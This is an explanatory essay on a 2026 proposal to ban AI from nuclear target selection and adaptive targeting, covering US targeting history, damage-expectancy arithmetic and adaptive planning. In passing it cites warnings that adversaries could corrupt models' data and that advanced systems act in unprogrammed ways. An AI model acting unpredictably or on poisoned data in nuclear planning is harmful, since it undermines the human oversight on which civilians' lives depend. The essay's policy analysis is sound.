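# AI in nuclear target selection and adaptive nuclear targeting: should it be prohibited?

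## The proposed ban and what it would cover

Nuclear-armed states draw up nuclear war plans that give a leader a set of attack options to choose from, each with its own targets, weapons and timing. Target selection is the job of deciding which places and forces go on the target list, and military staff do it long before anyone orders an attack. They can also add, drop or reorder targets as information comes in during a crisis or a nuclear war, which is called adaptive nuclear targeting. Both jobs involve sorting a lot of intelligence and matching many weapons to many targets, so they are obvious candidates for artificial intelligence.

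The question is whether AI should be allowed to help choose nuclear targets when a person still decides whether to attack. Few people defend letting a machine decide to launch, but there is much less agreement, and much less public discussion, about AI's role in target selection.

### Kimball's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Daryl Kimball proposed a ban on using AI to select nuclear targets. Kimball is executive director of the Arms Control Association, a membership organisation in Washington, and was addressing an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, Italy. He said in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that militaries should not use AI-assisted software to choose the targets in their nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive nuclear targeting" if anyone uses nuclear weapons in a conflict. He did not define AI-assisted software.

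The clause joins two bans that would apply at different times. The ban on selecting targets for war plans covers peacetime staff work, where planners have months or years and can check a program's output against other sources. The ban on adaptive nuclear targeting covers the period after someone has used a nuclear weapon, when planners are short of time, their information may be poor, and fast software would be most tempting. Someone could reasonably accept either ban and reject the other. If planners revise their nuclear options during a conventional war, before any nuclear use, the ban on adaptive targeting does not yet apply, and the ban on selecting targets for war plans applies only if a hurriedly written option counts as a war plan.

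Kimball offered the clause on targets as an example of a broader proposal. He wants nuclear-armed states to commit, through coordinated action or a binding agreement, to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants them to build "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into their command systems to block nuclear use or escalation that no human has approved. His other example, keeping AI that assists early warning and launch systems physically disconnected from launch authority, fits that description well. The clause on targets fits less well, because a person can still reject a target that software proposes and still decides whether to give the order to fire. Banning the software anyway requires the further argument that human approval is worth less when a machine has shaped what the human is approving.

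Most of Kimball's reasons can be read as versions of that argument. He warned that faster operations may endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. A president with little time could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment (automation bias), and software that merges many data sources may give leaders false confidence that they understand the situation. He added that language models make errors, that an adversary could corrupt their data, and that advanced systems sometimes behave in ways nobody programmed. These are plausible grounds for caution, but they concern AI in nuclear operations generally. Kimball cited no case of AI selecting a nuclear target, and he twice described this as "possibly" happening.

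In a September 2026 column, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, he again called for automated "firebreaks", this time as a subject for technical talks between states, and again worried about commanders who receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". He also asked for regular reports by military officials and for independent audits. The column does not include the clause on targets. It is much shorter than the speech, so the omission may mean nothing, but the speech alone is weak evidence that the ban is the Association's settled policy.

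### The Firebreaks project

The Association also runs a research project called Firebreaks with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funds it. The partners start from the view that earlier recommendations on AI and nuclear weapons were "tentative and scattershot", partly because the technology is new to militaries and partly because nuclear operations are opaque.

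According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page, scholars of AI policy and nuclear operations will first draw up a menu of specific policies. The partners will then test these policies in the American context, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario in their assigned roles. After that, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the proposals would work there too.

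No such menu appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page still lists it as a planned output of the project. Kimball's clause is therefore not a finding of the project, although he credited its coordinator, Xiaodon Liang, with research that informed the speech.

In November 2026 the Association's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, carried a feature, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), on turning the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". At an Association event on 11 September, Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argued that the most consequential risks may lie outside launch authority. In his *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he pointed to AI that speeds up decisions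 and shapes "what commanders believe to be true". He did not single out target selection there, but if he is right, a rule that covers only the final launch order would leave most of the problem unaddressed. That is a large part of the case for considering a rule about targets.

### Command, control and the president

The system around these decisions is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, plan, decide and send orders. In the United States it includes radars, satellites and airborne command posts, and it has to keep working during and after an attack on the country. By one estimate, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats, the US system is made up of about 250 separate systems.

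American doctrine lists five functions for the system to perform:

- Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and upkeep of nuclear forces.
- Planning is the writing and changing of plans for using the weapons.
- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information on forces, possible targets and world events.
- Decision-making is the review and consultation that go into a decision on nuclear use.
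- Force direction is the carrying out of that decision, including any order to stop.

Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that these are, strictly, functions of nuclear command and control, meaning the exercise of the president's authority, and that NC3 is the means of performing them. The list is useful for anyone drafting a rule. Target selection belongs under planning, but information about possible targets arrives through situation monitoring, so a ban that covered only planning would still let AI select the information planners see.

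Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS judges that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

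A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared options. The president can pick one of these or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, to prepare an alternative. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for quick decisions, and the military cut it down to a simpler list. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, a former aide compared the result to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president choosing from such a list presumably learns little about the individual targets within each option.

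### Why there may be only minutes

The severe time pressure in most accounts of nuclear decisions comes from one scenario, launch under attack. In this scenario, the United States fires its missiles before most of the enemy's warheads can land and destroy them or the command system that directs them. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that.

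Warning and launch procedures take up much of that half hour. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but ground radars can identify the missiles in flight only about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle. Officers then have to assess the data and bring the president into a conference. Once the president decides, the command centre needs about a minute to send out the order, and land-based missiles can fire about two minutes after their crews receive it. They cannot be recalled after launch. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

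A president does not have to launch under attack, though. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines may well survive a first strike, so the president can wait and retaliate later. In other scenarios, Shanahan notes, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate. The ten-minute limit therefore does little to support either side of an argument about peacetime target selection, which has no such deadline. It matters more for revising targets during an attack. Ten minutes may be enough to pick from a list of options but is hardly enough for people to write a new list, and Kimball fears that machine-made options would be used at that point.

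### Selecting a target and ordering a launch

Selecting a target puts a place on a list, and planners can later remove it. A launch order cannot be reversed once the missiles have left, and in the United States it comes from one person, who will usually have had no part in making the list. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop", quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, covers both acts by requiring a human operator's "selection and authorization to engage specific targets". But the definition applies to weapon systems and does not settle who or what may draft a war plan. Official promises of human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons.

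The bombing of Japan in 1945 is an early case in which target selection was separate from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle reads declassified documents as indicating that President Truman took no part in selecting the targets. The directive to the Air Force, issued on the authority of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki, and the commander had some latitude over which city to hit and when. Truman could have stopped the bombing but chose to let it go ahead against targets that others had selected.

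American standing orders from 1957 to 1968, codenamed Furtherance, provided for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Whoever carried out the orders would not have chosen which countries to attack. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the orders in October 1968, and he did.

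Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s, automated part of the launch process. By most accounts, it could send firing orders to surviving missiles after an attack had killed or cut off the leadership, with a small duty crew still involved. Automated launch is a separate issue from AI in target selection, and a ban on one would not cover the other.

In peacetime, the president's decision is not the only check against a badly chosen target. Planners, lawyers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary all help prepare or approve the options before they reach the president, and any of them might catch a mistake. During a launch under attack, they have little chance to do so. A president with a few minutes can refuse a whole option but cannot go through its targets one by one. So the claim that "a human still decides" is strongest where the reviewers have time and the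 means to question what the software proposed.

### What the public can know

Outsiders cannot tell whether those reviewers question it. The plans, the target lists and the president's guidance for nuclear planning are classified, although the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified description of the guidance. Knight-Boyle relied heavily on interviews with two former officials, Robert Kehler, who commanded Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Staff. Their accounts are good evidence about procedure but don't describe the current target list or the software behind it.

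It is unknown whether American planners already use AI to select nuclear targets. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to" the command's mission and help it interpret "vast data streams", according to testimony quoted by Kimball. Both statements could be accurate if the command uses AI to analyze intelligence outside the nuclear system. But the testimony could also refer to something closer to targeting, and the quoted words are not specific enough to tell.

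Most of the public material concerns the United States. Russia and China have published general assurances about human control, but far less is public about how their planners choose targets. Kimball addressed his proposed ban to all nine nuclear-armed states, and for most of them, what it would change has to be largely inferred.

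## How targets are selected for a nuclear war plan

American nuclear targeting starts with a short statement of what the president wants and ends with a list of aimpoints, the exact locations where planners aim weapons. In between, civilian officials and military staffs write increasingly specific instructions, and each makes choices that affect the list.

The best public account of the process is in two reports by GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, *Strategic Weapons* (1991) and *Strategic Weapons* (2012). The Pentagon did not show the auditors the war plan or the main guidance documents for either report, so they relied heavily on briefings and interviews and had limited means of checking what officials told them. In 2012 officials said the process had barely changed since 1991. The Joint Chiefs later published an unclassified doctrine on nuclear operations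 but soon moved it to a restricted site, according to *DoD Doctrine on Nuclear Operations Published, Taken Offline* by the Federation of American Scientists, which kept a copy available.

### The president's guidance

The president decides which potential adversaries the plan should cover, which broad categories of targets the military should be able to attack and what kinds of options it should prepare. In a 1981 directive, Ronald Reagan asked for a range of attack options and a secure reserve of weapons. In a 2002 directive, George W. Bush asked for a plan that would avoid an "all-or-nothing" response to a nuclear attack. He also told the military to hold at risk (be able to destroy) whatever an enemy's leaders value most.

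These are political and moral choices, and they leave a lot open. A leadership could value its army, its industry or its own survival most, and someone further down the chain of command has to decide which. *Obama and the Nuclear War Plan* (Kristensen, 2010) quotes James Ellis, a former head of Strategic Command, recalling that the president's direction to him was less than two pages long, while the Joint Staff's explanation of what the president meant ran to twenty-six pages.

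### Instructions from the Pentagon

The defense secretary turns the president's direction into an employment policy, which sets planning assumptions, types of attack option and the purpose of each type of attack. In 1991 this document was under 20 pages long. Civilian officials wrote it with the Joint Staff, which serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the secretary approved it. Among other things, they had to decide which industries count as supporting an enemy's war effort. This is one of the larger value judgments in the process, because a broad definition adds many more factories to the target list and puts the people who live near them at risk. The secretary also sets limits on collateral damage.

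Before changing the policy, the civilian drafters asked the target planners how they would interpret the new wording and how it would affect the plan. This was a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings, but it also gave the planners some influence over the rules they had to follow. Drawing on partly declassified studies, Kristensen (2001) concludes in *The Matrix of Deterrence* that Strategic Command had considerable leverage over nuclear policy in the 1990s, because presidential guidance was vague and very few people in the White House or Congress had read the plan. He does not claim that the command dictated policy, and a president could always have issued stricter guidance.

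The chairman then issues instructions, which in 1991 filled about 250 pages. In them, the chairman told planners how many options to prepare, what each should achieve and in what circumstances the president might use it. The chairman also sets the damage criteria, which specify how much damage is needed to put a target out of action. Planners can calculate what a given blast will do to a runway, but someone still has to judge whether closing it for a week is enough.

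One layer of guidance can become outdated when another changes. In 2012 the chairman's instructions still dated from 2004, although the secretary had issued a new policy in 2008. Officials had put off revising the instructions, first to wait for a review of nuclear posture and then for new presidential guidance.

### Choosing targets and aimpoints

Planners at Strategic Command choose the individual targets. They start with a Defense Intelligence Agency database of installations and select those that fit the guidance. In 1991 a separate target planning staff did this work, and GAO stated that the staff decided which installations to target and which weapon to assign to each. The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued the guidance but did not select the individual targets.

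The 1991 plan had four categories of targets:

- nuclear forces and the systems that control them
- military and political leadership
- other military forces
- industry and economic activity that supports a war

Strategists call attacks on the first category counterforce. The guidance made clear which categories mattered most but gave them no numerical values. According to Kristensen, the categories in the 2009 plan were very similar, even though the number of weapons had fallen greatly and the plan now covered several smaller adversaries.

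Planners then set the aimpoints. One aimpoint can cover several installations if they are close together. In 1991, long before anyone proposed adding machine learning to target selection, the staff used a computer model to find points where the lowest-yield weapon that could reach them would still do the required damage. The model accounted for the weapon's accuracy, explosive power and detonation height, as well as the target's location and hardness (its ability to withstand an explosion).

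### Damage expectancy

Planners judge an attack partly by its damage expectancy, which is the estimated probability that an assigned weapon will reach its target and do the required damage. According to GAO, it equals the probability of arrival multiplied by the probability of damage. The probability of arrival is the chance that the weapon survives until launch, functions properly and gets through any defenses.

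Suppose a weapon has a 0.9 chance of surviving, a 0.9 chance of working, a 0.95 chance of penetrating defenses and a 0.8 chance of doing the required damage if it arrives. These numbers are invented. The damage expectancy is then:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.62

So one weapon would fail about 38 percent of the time. If planners assigned two such weapons and their failures were independent, both would fail about 15 percent of the time, and the damage expectancy would rise to 0.85.

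The 0.85 figure depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 0.8 reflects doubt about how hard the target is. A target too hard for the first weapon is also too hard for the second, so the second helps only if the first fails to arrive. Two weapons then give a probability of about 0.76 instead of 0.85. Planners can assign weapons from different delivery systems to an important target. This protects against a fault in one type of missile, but not against a wrong estimate of the target.

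By 1991 American officials had revised their estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets several times. Only one of the revisions was made because the Soviets had changed the targets. The others came from new tests, computer models or intelligence. If such a revision cut the chance of damage in the example from 0.8 to 0.6, the figure for one weapon would fall to 0.46, and planners would need three weapons to get back to about 0.84. An analyst's new assessment could therefore add a weapon to the plan even if the target had not changed.

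Officials told GAO that planners tended to make conservative estimates because they wanted to be sure of achieving their objectives. This caution compounds when planners multiply the estimates together. Taking 0.05 off each of the four numbers in the example reduces the result from 0.62 to 0.49.

The 1991 plan did not require a set damage expectancy for each option, so someone had to judge whether an option's figure was good enough. A figure of 60 percent meant a 60 percent chance of damaging any eligible target to the specified level. In the other 40 percent of cases, the damage could range from none to almost enough. Damage expectancy did not measure how many people would die or whether the attack would help end the war.

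### Dividing four weapons among three targets

Weapon allocation means matching available weapons to targets to meet set goals within set limits. A small example with invented numbers shows how much the allocation depends on the goals. A planner has four weapons and three targets, A, B and C, which someone has valued at 10, 6 and 5 points. Each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, independently of the others, and the planner wants to maximize the expected total value of the targets destroyed.

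The first weapon on A is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A second weapon on A matters only if the first one fails, which happens 40 percent of the time, so it adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Target | Value | First weapon adds | Second weapon adds | Third weapon adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| B | 6 | 3.6 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| C | 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.48 |

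The planner takes the four largest gains, which are 6.0, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.4. That puts two weapons on A and one each on B and C, for an expected total of 15 points.

Now suppose B is close to a town, and someone decides to subtract 4 points for civilian harm for each weapon used on it. The first weapon on B is now worth 3.6 − 4 = −0.4 points, so the plan no longer includes B. Its weapon goes to C, where it adds 1.2 points. The new plan puts two weapons on A and two on C, for a total of 12.6 points. With the same penalty, the old plan would score 11.

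The weapons and arithmetic are the same in both cases. Only the penalty for civilian harm changes, and no calculation can determine the right penalty. Any penalty above 2.4 points would have removed B. Changing a target's value can also change the list. With no penalty, if someone values C at 2 points instead of 5, C drops out and B gets two weapons. Whoever sets these numbers therefore largely determines the list, even if someone else, or a program, allocates the weapons.

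Real planning involves far more targets and constraints, and the values may never appear as numbers. But a program that ranks targets needs some measure of what matters. If the guidance does not provide one, the planners or the people who write the software have to.

### Timing, legal review and packaging

Once planners have matched weapons to targets, they work out routes and timing. One weapon's explosion can interfere with another weapon, so they vary launch times or adjust aircraft speeds. They also check for overlap with other plans. Most of this is technical, but the guidance may require them to schedule some targets early, which is a judgment about priorities.

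Lawyers also take part in planning and targeting. Under American doctrine, nuclear weapons must be aimed at military objectives, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military objective. No formula determines what is excessive. A legal limit differs from the charge in the example, which a high enough value can outweigh. With a charge of 4 points, raising B's value from 6 to 9 would return it to the plan, whereas a firm limit would keep it out whatever its value. The collateral-damage rules of 1991 apparently could work as a firm limit, since officials told GAO that the rules might keep a strategically important installation out of an option.

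Planners group the targets into options for the president. In 1991 they followed a rule called attack option purity, which required all the targets assigned to a particular missile or bomber to belong to the same option. This kept the plan orderly but presumably made it harder to split a large option into smaller ones.

The finished plan went to the Joint Staff and then to the chairman for approval. The civilians who checked that it followed the guidance were "select individuals" in one Pentagon office. Officials said the president was briefed on the plan in 1989 and 1990. So only a few people could have caught a poor choice of target, and most of them would have seen a summary.

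### Why the first plan was so rigid

The first integrated plan was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. It coordinated the Air Force's and Navy's strategic nuclear weapons for an attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A new target planning staff completed it in December 1960 after only four months' work. The staff's director also headed Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

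Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), once top secret, records criticism that began before the plan took effect. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, thought the planners had followed their instructions faithfully, but he worried that the cautious damage criteria in those instructions could lead to overkill and a demand for very large forces.

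One rule required at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each release point. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of getting through, planners need two, which gives an 84 percent chance that at least one arrives. The real plan averaged about 85 percent. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders also objected to the high level of damage and civilian casualties. They wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have reduced the number of weapons needed.

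SIOP-62 also used a system of point values for targets, and the Navy complained that it served Strategic Air Command's needs above those of other commands. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for nuclear missions, but its complaint shows that officers at the time understood that the scoring could favor one command. The Pacific commander's representative warned that, if the methods stayed the same, the next plan would again find a use for every available weapon and commit them to the largest possible initial strike. Targeting can therefore go wrong even when the point values are correct, because planners who start with a large arsenal and a duty to use it well tend to find targets for it.

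General Thomas Power, who directed the target planning, considered the existing guidance good enough for another year. He and the Joint Chiefs pointed out that the plan already had some flexibility, since a president could, for example, spare particular countries or recall bombers after launch. The Kennedy administration wanted more flexibility, and its guidance for SIOP-63 set out three tasks and five attack options.

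Some of the rigidity came from the complexity of the planning. Around 1990, a new plan took about 18 months to develop. Planners made minor revisions during the year but left major ones for the next plan, because officials feared that large changes could make the current one "unworkable". When thousands of weapons have to avoid interfering with one another, moving a few can affect many others.

### The search for limited options

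The five options were still enormous when Richard Nixon received his first briefing on them in January 1969. According to *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, even the smallest options used about 3,200 weapons in 1971. Planners could withhold attacks on some targets or on whole countries, but the plan included nothing resembling a small strike.

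Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, doubted that anyone would believe a threat to launch such an attack over a regional crisis. Kissinger pressed the Pentagon for smaller options and for several years got very little. In a 1969 report, the Joint Chiefs argued that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Another study found that the United States could carry out a prepared attack well, but that its command centers lacked the "combination of survivability and capability" needed for a limited nuclear war, a problem that more attack options would not have fixed.

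Officials also disagreed about whether a limited nuclear war could stay limited. Richard Yudkin, an Air Force general, accepted that any nuclear use would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but he expected the pressure against one to be stronger on both sides. A senior CIA official considered a limited Soviet attack on the United States the least likely contingency. According to Burr, Kissinger dismissed doubts about controlling escalation. No one has been able to test either view.

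In early 1974 Nixon signed a memorandum ordering a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options". Burr describes the Pentagon's effort to produce them as "not altogether successful". By 2009 the options ranged from attacks with hundreds of warheads to attacks with a few. The large attack plans took months to modify, but planners could draw up the small ones within hours using methods developed since the 1990s.

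### The size of the target list

Only a few figures for the size of the list are public, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Date | Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1,700 to 6,500 | Installations, depending on the attack option | Burr |
| Mid-1980s | About 16,000 | Targets in the whole plan | Kristensen |
| 1991 | About 7,000 | Targets in the whole plan | Kristensen |
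| 2001 | 2,500 to 3,000 | Targets in the whole plan, by unofficial estimates | Kristensen |

The 1971 figures come from declassified government records, while the later ones come from an outside researcher and are less certain. The first row covers single options and the second covers the whole plan, so the difference between 6,500 and 16,000 does not show an increase.

The 1971 figures also show why installations and weapons should be counted separately. The smallest preemptive option assigned about 3,200 weapons to 1,700 installations, mostly nuclear forces outside cities. The largest added other military forces and urban industry, and assigned about 4,200 weapons to 6,500 installations. That is nearly four times as many installations, but less than a third more weapons. Many of the added installations were close together and could share an aimpoint. A long target list therefore does not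 necessarily mean a large attack, and taking a few installations in a crowded area off the list might not reduce the number of weapons assigned.

The drop from 16,000 to 7,000 targets followed several years of internal Pentagon review. Political change in Eastern Europe may explain part of it, but officials also seem to have changed their minds about what belonged on the list, which they could do without giving up any weapons. Treaty cuts can't explain the drop, because the United States and the Soviet Union didn't sign the first strategic arms reduction treaty until July 1991.

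A 1991 Strategic Air Command study used a rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, to allow for weapons that failed to arrive. It assumed that any weapon that arrived would destroy its target. Kristensen calculates that at that ratio, 6,000 warheads would cover 2,400 aimpoints and roughly 2,500 to 3,500 installations.

No more recent official figure appears to exist. GAO reported in 2012 that the categories and number of targets had changed significantly since 1991, but it removed the numbers from the public version.

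### The guidance under review in 2026

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its nuclear employment guidance, which it last updated in 2024. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, said in August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises. Nixon and Kissinger wanted something similar. In September, Klippenstein published testimony (*Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, 2026) in which Colby described the Pentagon as "increasing" the president's nuclear options.

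NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation, the aim of destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The Arms Control Association welcomes that change in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), arguing that damage limitation has driven up the number of warheads for decades and gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis. It opposes the additional regional options because it thinks they make nuclear war more likely. Supporters of a larger force reply that superiority in long-range weapons makes a limited threat credible and stops an opponent from escalating.

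A White House committee's study completed in January 1972 found that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear force, and so could do little to limit damage to the United States. Yet destroying that force was the first task in the American war plan, and it took up most of the weapons.

If the new guidance relaxes the requirement, planners could probably take many nuclear-force targets off the list, or at least assign fewer weapons to them. But adding regional options would create more planning work, because each option would need its own targets, timing and legal review, and planners would have to keep all of them up to date.

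## How a nuclear plan is changed in a crisis or a war

Strategic Command cannot write an option for every crisis in advance, and the ones it writes go out of date. If a president wants an option that has not been written, or a target has moved, someone has to change the plan at short notice. The military calls this adaptive planning. American planners began building computer systems for it in the early 1990s, decades before today's AI tools existed.

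### Why planners wanted speed

For most of the Cold War, planners focused mainly on the Soviet Union and China and had years to study the targets. In January 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the military to plan for nuclear operations against other countries that could develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kristensen (1998) uses declassified documents in *Nuclear Futures* to show how poorly the existing system suited that task. Some of its software could not process targets south of the equator. Planners were used to updating the plan over years, but now expected to need changes monthly or even weekly.

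General Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, wanted planners to work from "generic targets" instead of a specific enemy and scenario, because nobody knew which country they would need to plan against next. They might, for example, work out how to attack a certain type of bunker and fill in the location once a crisis began. Butler, who introduced adaptive planning, later rejected one of its main uses, calling nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack an "outmoded idea".

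Another reason was that planners expected Russia to put a larger share of its missiles on mobile launchers, and some of the new regional targets could move too. The United States was also cutting its arsenal while its targets became more scattered, so planners expected to have to shift weapons between regions.

Presidents also had reason to want quick changes to the plan, as Nixon's long search for smaller options had shown. If none of the prepared options suits a president, how long it takes to get another depends largely on adaptive planning.

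### The "living SIOP"

In December 1992 Strategic Command assigned ten people to design a more flexible planning process. They proposed a "living SIOP", named after the main war plan. Planners would analyze changes in guidance, forces and targets continuously instead of rewriting a fixed plan from time to time. The living SIOP took effect in April 1994.

According to Kristensen, it cut the time for a complete revision from between 14 and 18 months to six months. The plan finished in spring 1993 had taken nearly 17 months even though it covered far fewer targets than its predecessors, so a shorter target list alone had not made planning much faster. Six months is still far too slow for a crisis.

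The living SIOP also makes it harder to separate Kimball's two bans. If planners revise the plan continuously, the same people and software probably update the target list in peacetime and change the plan in a war. A program that helped with the peacetime updates would already be in place when a war began, and someone would have to turn it off.

The command also rebuilt its computers and software, known as the Strategic War Planning System. *History of the United States Strategic Command* (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004), the command's official history, dates the start of this work to November 1992. The command wanted a shorter planning cycle, better tools for crises and closer links with the regional commands. In May 1994 it also took on the job of preparing nuclear options for those commands, over strong opposition, especially from Atlantic Command. As a result, its planners "began to see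 the target as strategic, not the war plan". This meant they had to be able to plan an attack on a single target anywhere, outside the main plan.

To change a plan, planners also need to know which weapons they have. In the early 1990s, senior officers at Strategic Command found it very hard to tell which forces were available on a given day, because other operations kept borrowing bombers and tanker aircraft. Updating their model each year took more than forty people. In a year, and for less than a million dollars, the command built a replacement that showed where forces were and how long it would take to recall them and make them ready. Some of the delay in changing a plan therefore came from poor record-keeping, which the command could fix with fairly simple software.

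### How long a change takes

Kristensen's 1998 report also gives the goals of military research programs, which were much more ambitious than the living SIOP. The last row of the table comes from his later account of the 2009 plan.

| Task | Earlier time | New time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the whole main plan | 14 to 18 months | 6 months | Reported in 1998 |
| Plan critical options within it | Months | Days | Research goal |
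| Replan a limited option | Not given | Under 30 minutes | Research goal |
| Generate the whole main plan | 14 to 18 months | Under 24 hours | Research goal |
| Retarget weapons against targets that can move | Not given | Up to 1,000 targets a day | Research goal |
| Draw up a small attack plan | Not given | Hours | Reported for 2009 |

There is no public evidence that the programs met these goals. At 1,000 targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have 86 seconds to review each target. Twenty teams splitting the work would have about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough for a straightforward case. Well before modern AI, then, planners were aiming for speeds that would strain human review.

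Loading a target into a missile is much quicker than planning the attack. Strategic Command studied aiming its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, which the United States and Russia agreed to do in 1994. It expected to be able to return them to their war-plan targets "within minutes", according to Clark and colleagues, but those targets were already in the plan. A new target takes longer because someone first has to find it, choose an aimpoint and check the attack against the rest of the plan.

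The Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network has since replaced the Strategic War Planning System. There appears to be no public information on how long planners need to change a nuclear option on the current network, or how much of the work its software does without them.

### Global Strike

In January 2003 Strategic Command took on the Global Strike mission, to give the president quick options for attacking targets anywhere in the world. The mission's plan, CONPLAN 8022, relied mainly on conventional weapons, cyber operations and other non-nuclear means, but it included a nuclear option. *Global Strike* (Kristensen, 2006) describes CONPLAN 8022 as a plan for striking first, before an opponent could use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

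The Global Strike plan was meant for speed but took a long time to set up. The command had a first concept within four months and finished a second version in November 2003. It issued the operations order in August 2004, 19 months after receiving the mission, and then assigned particular bombers, missiles and submarines to specific high-value targets. Global Strike shows that the United States wanted to be able to attack quickly, but it is weaker evidence that planners could choose new targets quickly, because they had selected at least some targets in advance.

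Kristensen asks why the plan needed a nuclear option, since Strategic Command had told a Pentagon review in 1993 that it could already plan limited nuclear missions adaptively in response to an attack. He infers that officials had lowered the threshold for nuclear use, or at least changed their view of when in a conflict it might happen. That is possible, but officials may also have wanted every type of weapon in one plan so that a president could compare the choices.

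The case for adaptive planning was reasonable. The National Academy of Sciences recommended it to make the Cold War plan less rigid, and a president with a small option is less likely to have to choose between a massive attack and nothing. Kristensen replies that small, tailored options make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable and give them more roles. Both effects could be real. Which matters more depends on whether the president would otherwise have ordered a larger nuclear attack or none, and there is no good way to find out.

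### Adaptive planning in recent official texts

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, names "adaptive nuclear planning" as one of five essential functions of NC3. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) highlight the phrase in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Elsewhere they cite the same review for a list that has only "planning", as the list in military doctrine does. The difference hardly matters for someone drafting a rule, because changing a plan is a form of planning and so both lists cover it.

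The three authors take the word "adaptive" to mark a shift towards AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options. This reading seems too strong. Butler was using the term in 1993 for a system that had nothing to do with current AI, so its appearance in 2022 is not evidence that AI selects or ranks nuclear targets.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in his 2025 posture statement that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). He also said there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that adoption was not yet complete. He promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Choosing targets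 could well count as informing those decisions, but the quoted passage does not mention targets or adaptive planning.

### The parts of an adaptive targeting system

The most detailed public description of how adaptive targeting might work is in the July 2025 primer. Saltini and colleagues divide it into six parts:

- Databases hold the locations of possible targets and the intelligence about them.
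- Dynamic analysis ranks the targets by threat, importance and current position.
- Live data changes the ranking as forces move or new threats appear.
- Distribution carries approved changes to ships, submarines and other forces.
- Operator override lets officers inspect the evidence and reject or adjust a recommendation.
- Reassessment uses images and other sensors to check the results of a strike and update the list.

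In the primer's account, the system "automatically adjusts the target priority list", and officers review the changes before anyone carries them out. This order matters for human control because the officers start from a list that software has already reordered. They can reject a target near the top, but they may never look at one that has dropped to the bottom. A rule requiring a person to approve each selected target would not solve that problem.

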